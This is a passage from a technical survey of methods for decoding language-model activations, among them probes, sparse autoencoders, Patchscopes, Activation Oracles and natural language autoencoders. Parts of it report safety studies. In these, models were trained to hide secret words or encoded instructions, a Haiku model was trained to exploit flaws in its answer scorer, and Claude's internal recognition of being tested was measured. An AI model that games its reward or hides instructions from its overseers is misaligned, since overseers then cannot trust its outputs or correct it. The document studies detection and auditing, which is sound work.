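A model also has to track grammar, which it can do without representing the names of grammatical categories. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of questions about the same short passage, one to predict the next word and one to name the word's part of speech.

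In one passage the next word had to be an adjective. When the question was about the word itself, the model predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the top J-lens tokens while it read the passage. Related tokens did appear, at three positions, when the question was about the part of speech. Past-tense passages gave a similar result. The model followed the grammar in both conditions, so it must have had the information each time.

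Line length showed the same pattern when the model had to break lines or report how many characters they contained. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model for the first letter of the count written as a word, so that it had to use the count without reporting it. It answered "F" for a count in the forties. Numbers appeared in the J-lens at even more positions than when the model had to report the count. Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to "S".

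From experiments like these, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that most of a model's features lie outside the J-space, including those that track parts of speech and line lengths. However, they test for the word that names a property, and the property may affect tokens in another way. A direction that prepares the model to write an adjective should slightly raise the scores of many adjectives, but not the score of the word "adjective", which the model would seldom write next. Someone could infer the property from fifty adjectives scattered through a ranking, but the top few tokens might not reveal it.

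### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without starting from the vocabulary. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's intermediate vectors from a limited number of parts:

h = b + Σ f_i d_i + error

The vector b is a constant. Each d_i is a learned direction, called a feature, and f_i ≥ 0 is its activation on this particular vector. There are usually many more features than coordinates, in line with the superposition hypothesis. Training minimises the squared length of the error plus a penalty on the activations, for example

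‖error‖² + λ Σ f_i

so that only a few features are active at a time. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for fewer or weaker activations. According to Barez and colleagues, the method builds on decades of research on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had used it on models with billions of parameters.

In the earlier example of a J-space decomposition, the vector (3, 0, 2, 6) consisted of 3 times "spider", 2 times "legs" and a remainder of (0, 0, 0, 6), which no J-lens vector could represent. A sparse autoencoder trained on many vectors from that model might capture most of this remainder by learning the direction (0, 0, 0, 1) and giving it an activation of 5.5, which would leave an error of (0, 0, 0, 0.5). Researchers would then collect the texts with the highest activations. If these were all stories in the past tense, they would name the feature "past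 tense".

The feature's name comes from the texts that activate it, so it doesn't depend on a token. Multiplying d_i by the output matrix gives a token readout for the same feature. This readout may show nothing useful, because a feature can matter by affecting where an attention head attends or by activating a later MLP neuron. In the country example, the request for a capital would be a useful feature even with no effect on any logit at its own layer.

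The texts that activate a feature also may not show how it affects the output. Nadaf cites Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who found that features responding to a concept in the input rarely steer the output towards it. Choosing features by their activating texts could therefore make sparse autoencoders seem worse at steering than they are. Arad and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders steer well if researchers select the right features.

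### Errors and unstable features

The error term can contain important information even when it is small. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never explained more than a tenth of the vectors' variance, yet it accounted for most of the effect of swapping an unstated concept. An autoencoder that explained 90% of the variance could in principle miss that component entirely. Conversely, when a vector has a massive activation, a coordinate thousands of times larger than a typical one, reproducing that coordinate accurately lowers the squared error far more than anything else does. A better test than squared error is to put the rebuilt vector back into the model and measure how much the model's predictions worsen.

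Barez and colleagues list several further problems:

- **Dead features** never activate.
- **Duplicates** are separate features for nearly the same thing.
- **Splitting** divides one concept among several narrower features.
- **Absorption** makes a general feature stay silent when a more specific one is active.
- **Instability** means that training again from a different random start produces different features.

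The penalty on activations can cause some of these problems by itself. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1), so that a red car is (1, 1). Reconstructing (1, 1) from the "red" and "car" directions takes activations of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A dedicated "red car" direction, (0.71, 0.71), needs an activation of only 1.41. If red cars are common in the training text, the autoencoder lowers its penalty by learning the dedicated feature. The "red" feature then does not activate on red cars, and anyone using it to find every mention of red would miss them. The model in this example has no separate "red car" direction, so the feature comes from the way the autoencoder was trained.

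Features that change from one training run to the next are a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of what a model represents, but they matter less for someone looking for hypotheses. Both descriptions of the red car are accurate, and an intervention can test either. Sparse autoencoders are appealing mainly because they can find features nobody thought to look for.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* rates the value vectors in a model's own MLP blocks as almost as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features, so interpretability alone doesn't justify training an autoencoder. But value vectors describe only what a block writes, and can't decompose the whole residual stream as an autoencoder can.

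### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe tests for a property that the researcher chooses in advance, so the result needs no interpretation afterwards. The property doesn't have to correspond to a token, but the probe can't find properties that nobody chose to look for.

A probe can also learn the task itself, so researchers compare its accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task that uses random labels. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced these controls. In a part-of-speech experiment, the control task gives every word a fixed random label, so that "cat" might always be category 3, and a probe can only succeed by memorising the labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

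Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 60% on the control, and a larger probe scores 96% and 93%. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 3 points, compared with 35 for the linear probe. Its accuracy is weak evidence of how the vector represents grammar, because it does almost as well on labels that the model can't have represented.

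Nadaf used a control of this kind to check the ten cases where steering worked and the logit lens failed. Nadaf trained a probe, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, to output the answer, then tested it on queries left out of its training. In five of the ten cases, the probe found the answer well enough and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. For capitals in Llama, it ranked the answer in the top ten 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the control. Here, too, the vector seems to contain information the lenses couldn't read.

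The control also prevented a false conclusion about the task of naming an object's colour. The probe scored between 82% and 88% in all six models, but the control scored at least as high in each. The answers included only about eight colours, so a probe could list nearly all of them in its ten guesses without using the vector.

Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder in the study. Three of them are colour tasks, where the test allows ten guesses but there are only about eight possible answers. The control therefore scores near the maximum, and the real probe has almost no room to do better. Counting only the top guess would have been more informative.

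Capitals pose a different problem. Nearly every capital belongs to one country, so a probe tested on new countries has to output tokens that were never correct answers in its training. It can succeed mainly where capitals share a first token, as San José and San Salvador may. The same problem would also explain why the probe scored only 7.9% on Llama's antonyms, where the logit lens scored 62.1%. The probe is more flexible than the lens but not better at every task, and its failures are weak evidence that an answer is missing.

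"Invisible" means only that this kind of probe, trained on the available examples, couldn't recover the information about the country. The vector can't have lost that information, given the injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues.

The usual argument for simple probes is that a powerful enough probe could decode almost any property. However, later layers are themselves nonlinear and may use information that a linear probe can't detect, which is the argument for more complex probes. A control task helps with either kind, but it tests only the probe, so showing that the model uses the property still requires an intervention.

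That may not matter for monitoring, as with the sleeper-agent detector. But such a detector depends on the correlation continuing to hold, so it needs testing on kinds of prompts that weren't used to build it.

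## Describing a vector in sentences

A sentence can state how its parts are connected, unlike a list of tokens such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". It can also express a negation, a request or a guess about the user, which a single token often cannot. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 ten-token sequences. Most are nonsense, but the rest can express far more than one token can.

Researchers use a language model to write the sentence for a given vector. The model can write a fluent description based mostly on its own knowledge rather than on the vector. Single-token lenses mostly avoid this problem because they apply little more than a fixed matrix to the vector.

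### Inserting a vector into another prompt

The simplest methods need no training. One is Patchscopes, which Kaplan and colleagues used to have Llama 2 7B repeat words that have no token of their own. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Chen and colleagues developed a closely related method, SelfIE, at about the same time. Patchscopes works as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and save the vector h at the position of interest.
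2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder and encourages the model to put the placeholder's meaning into words.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the placeholder's vector at a chosen layer with h.
4. Let the model continue the text.

Barez and colleagues give the example prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", in which h replaces the vector at the question mark. The repetition encourages the model to name whatever h represents. Other prompts can be more specific. If h comes from "United Kingdom" and is inserted into a prompt about a country's largest city, the model may answer "London". This doesn't show that h encoded London, because h may have encoded only the country and the layers after the insertion may have retrieved the city.

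The model also never received vectors in this way during training, so it may distort them or lose part of their content. Researchers often compensate by inserting the vector at every layer in turn and counting a success if any output contains the answer, which gives each vector 32 chances in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) scored Patchscopes this way on six sets of factual questions and got an average accuracy of 38%. When they took the vector from layer 15 and inserted it at only one layer, accuracy was about 10%.

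### Training a model to answer questions about vectors

Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to decode vectors by answering questions about them, a task they call LatentQA. Each training example consists of vectors, a question about them and the correct answer, which the researchers know because they put it into the text that produces the vectors. In one example, the text instructs an assistant to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions a sense of self-assured victory. The decoder receives the vectors and the question but not the instruction, so it must learn to get the answer from the vectors.

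Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could also handle questions very different from those in its training. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose vectors it reads. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, a placeholder for each vector and a question. After an early layer, the oracle adds each vector v to the placeholder's own vector h:

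h_new = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). Because the formula rescales v to the length of h, the oracle can accept vectors from any layer and even differences between two models' vectors.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an assistant's instructions, from the dataset of Pan and colleagues
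- yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the vectors

The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Including this task improved results on most tests when the total number of training examples was held at 400,000. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

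In the main tests, the oracles had to report information that appeared nowhere in the input text. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each been trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it had been trained not to reveal. The oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that type. On two of three such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best text-only method, which had the model complete a message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

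Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's vectors and the original model's. An auditing program used the oracles' answers to work out what the fine-tuning had changed. It scored an average of 2 out of 5, which means it typically identified the subject, such as risky financial advice. An existing method did equally well but needed tuning for each task. On seven classification datasets that weren't used in their training, the oracles did better than untrained copies of the models. The untrained copies scored near chance, which may partly reflect the prompt format.

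The oracles often give wrong answers, and because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty, they usually answer even when they have little evidence.

### Natural language autoencoders

To train a question-answering decoder, researchers need vectors whose content they already know, and to use it they need to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that requires neither. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a vector h and writes a description z, and the reconstructor receives only z and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

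‖h − ĥ‖²

so a description counts as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from it.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, because words are discrete and the error can't pass back through them as a gradient. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones with the smallest errors more likely.

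At first, the verbaliser produced nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer vector in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with ordinary fine-tuning. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the vector at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vector from the summary. In early trials without this step, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

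They measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. For example, if the only vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the average squared distance from it is 0.5. If the reconstructions are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), the average squared error is 0.125, and the FVE is 0.75. Reconstructing the average every time would score 0. The component that all vectors share therefore can't inflate the score, as it can with cosine similarity.

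The summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for NLAs trained on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The unexplained 20% to 40% of the variance could still be important, just as the J-space component in Sonnet 4.5 was important despite being small.

### What the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against information the vectors should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text implies it. Scores on five such tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score rose from 83% to 86%. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

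The case studies are more informative. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only apparent clue. The researchers then suspected that some training examples paired an English prompt with a reply in another language, and they found such examples in the training data.

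The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. The NLA's description of the vector at the end of a poem's first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made similar changes to related words. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's own vector. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half of the trials. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number but was shown that even numbers earned a reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. This edit didn't name the new answer, so it can't have worked simply by making a named word more likely.

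These experiments are better evidence for the reconstructor than for the verbaliser. A vector for "mouse" minus "rabbit" might change the rhyme even if the original vector had nothing to do with rabbits. The reward experiment was also sensitive to small changes in the prompt and apparently couldn't be reproduced through the public version of the model.

The best-known application is checking whether Claude recognises that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the descriptions showed signs of this recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested.

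It is hard to tell whether the target model or the verbaliser recognised the test. The verbaliser is a version of Claude, and one of its descriptions mentions the format of SWE-bench. It might identify a benchmark from details in the vector even if the target model hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than the vector encodes, but think this is less likely when it has only one vector to work from.

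They also added a direction for "being tested" to the model's vectors, and the descriptions then mentioned tests more often. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to the vectors, but it doesn't settle whether the model or the system writing the descriptions concludes that an ordinary conversation is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

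### False details

The descriptions contain many false claims, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA's description falsely stated that the text mentioned a historical source. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify individual errors.

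The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the writing got worse. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but not claims about what the model intends or believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

They argue that unprompted descriptions still have an advantage over answers to questions, because a question can suggest its own answer. When they fine-tuned Opus 4.6 verbalisers to answer questions, simple rewordings raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. In one case, the decoder produced a made-up explanation involving memorable brand names in response to a question about a reply on bypassing electronic locks.

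Another limitation is that NLAs need a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing every position in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

### The vector's information or the describer's

Li and colleagues tested whether earlier decoders described the vectors at all. They used factual questions from previous evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and compared Patchscopes and a LatentQA decoder with the same language model reading only the text. If the decoders had gained anything from the vectors beyond the text, they should have done better.

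The researchers then fine-tuned models on facts about made-up people, such as their country and favourite food. In one version the facts suited the names, in another the researchers shuffled the facts, and in a third they invented the countries and foods too. The decoders hadn't learned these facts, so they could only get them from the vectors. The table gives average accuracy on the factual questions and accuracy on the made-up people's countries.

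| Questions | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Real facts, Ministral 8B | 68% | 27% | 61% |
| Countries that suit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled countries | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented countries | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the real facts, neither decoder did better on average than the model reading the text. For the made-up people, the LatentQA decoder seemed to succeed only where it could guess the country from the name. Decoders reading a model trained on the shuffled facts were better at giving the original facts than the shuffled ones the model had learned.

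Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the vectors. A language model that answered the real-fact questions from these reconstructions averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA decoder. A decoder could therefore succeed by inferring the text and then answering from its own knowledge. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity theorem implies that a vector almost always identifies its text in principle, so better decoders could still do this.

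In a further experiment, the decoder was given the invented facts but the target model wasn't. The LatentQA decoder gave the invented answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the type of fact. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful decoder would have scored zero. But each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing alone would score about 10% or more, which could explain the low end of the range but less easily the high end.

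The zeros for invented facts may also overstate the problem, because the vectors might not contain a person's favourite food in an easily readable form when the prompt gives only the name. Karvonen and colleagues note that even linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on their own version of the shuffled facts. Accuracy in the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Because a name gives no clue to shuffled facts, this suggests that oracles get some information from the vectors. Some of the gain might come from learning to give more typical answers. Running the same oracle on vectors from the original model, which never learned the facts, would measure how much.

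The same question arises in Anthropic's main test of NLAs for auditing. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Some of the training documents described a fictional Oxford study of these flaws. An automated auditor had to discover the model's motive. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

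Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built this NLA from the altered model itself, so its verbaliser had already learned from the fictional documents. When the verbaliser named the Oxford study, it may have drawn on its own weights rather than the vector. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it does matter for the claim that the text describes the vector. However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the scoring system as their common cause, which suggests that the verbaliser's own knowledge wasn't enough to identify that cause.

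### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A low reconstruction error shows that a description contains enough information to identify the vector, but not that the description is true. Suppose a verbaliser writes "dog" for every cat vector and "cat" for every dog vector. The reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild every vector perfectly, although every description would be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this objection in general terms.

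Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so the verbaliser doesn't seem to rely on a code in its exact wording. But these tests wouldn't detect the swap, because "dog" would remain "dog" in the paraphrase and become "chien" in French.

In the summer of 2026, researchers tried something close to the swap on Qwen2.5-7B, using the published NLA code. They trained one NLA on ordinary summaries from Claude and another on summaries Claude had deliberately made false. They had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, and partly true claims received partial credit.

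| Starting summaries | Plausible before reinforcement learning | Plausible after | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs reconstructed vectors almost equally well, although one wrote about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. With the ordinary summaries, reinforcement learning improved the reconstructions but made the claims worse.

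One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the measurable variance may therefore come from the last token and a rough theme, so the rest of the description may have little effect on the score.

Training removed some irrelevant material. When the researchers had Claude end every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because it used space without helping the reconstruction. False claims that vary with the text may survive because they still help identify the vector.

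The experiment used one small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in the published setup, and limited descriptions to 150 tokens. Larger NLAs seem to be more accurate. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the researchers cite accuracy rates of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for names and other entities, and 24% for details. But that NLA had a lower FVE than the small one, 0.61 compared with 0.70, so FVE is a poor guide to an NLA's accuracy. The decline during training may be specific to the small model, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims.

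*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a published NLA could distinguish a true description from a similar false one. The NLA's reconstructor stood in for a human reader, with the advantage of access to the original vector. It ranked the right description above descriptions of vectors from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only by one false claim, it ranked the original description higher 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

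The 60.2% comes from a small sample (n = 35) and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is compatible with chance. The test may also be harder than it looks, because Denamganaï treated the NLA's own description as the true one, and such descriptions contain many false claims. If the original claim was false, the test compared two false claims, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor the original.

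Denamganaï proposes adding comparisons between true and false descriptions to the training, so that the verbaliser is rewarded for ruling out close alternatives. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately and also scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor, one not trained alongside the verbaliser. If that reconstructor had learned the usual meanings of words, it would expose the swap, because it would turn "dog" into a dog vector. It would be less useful for catching a false detail that hardly changes the reconstructed vector.
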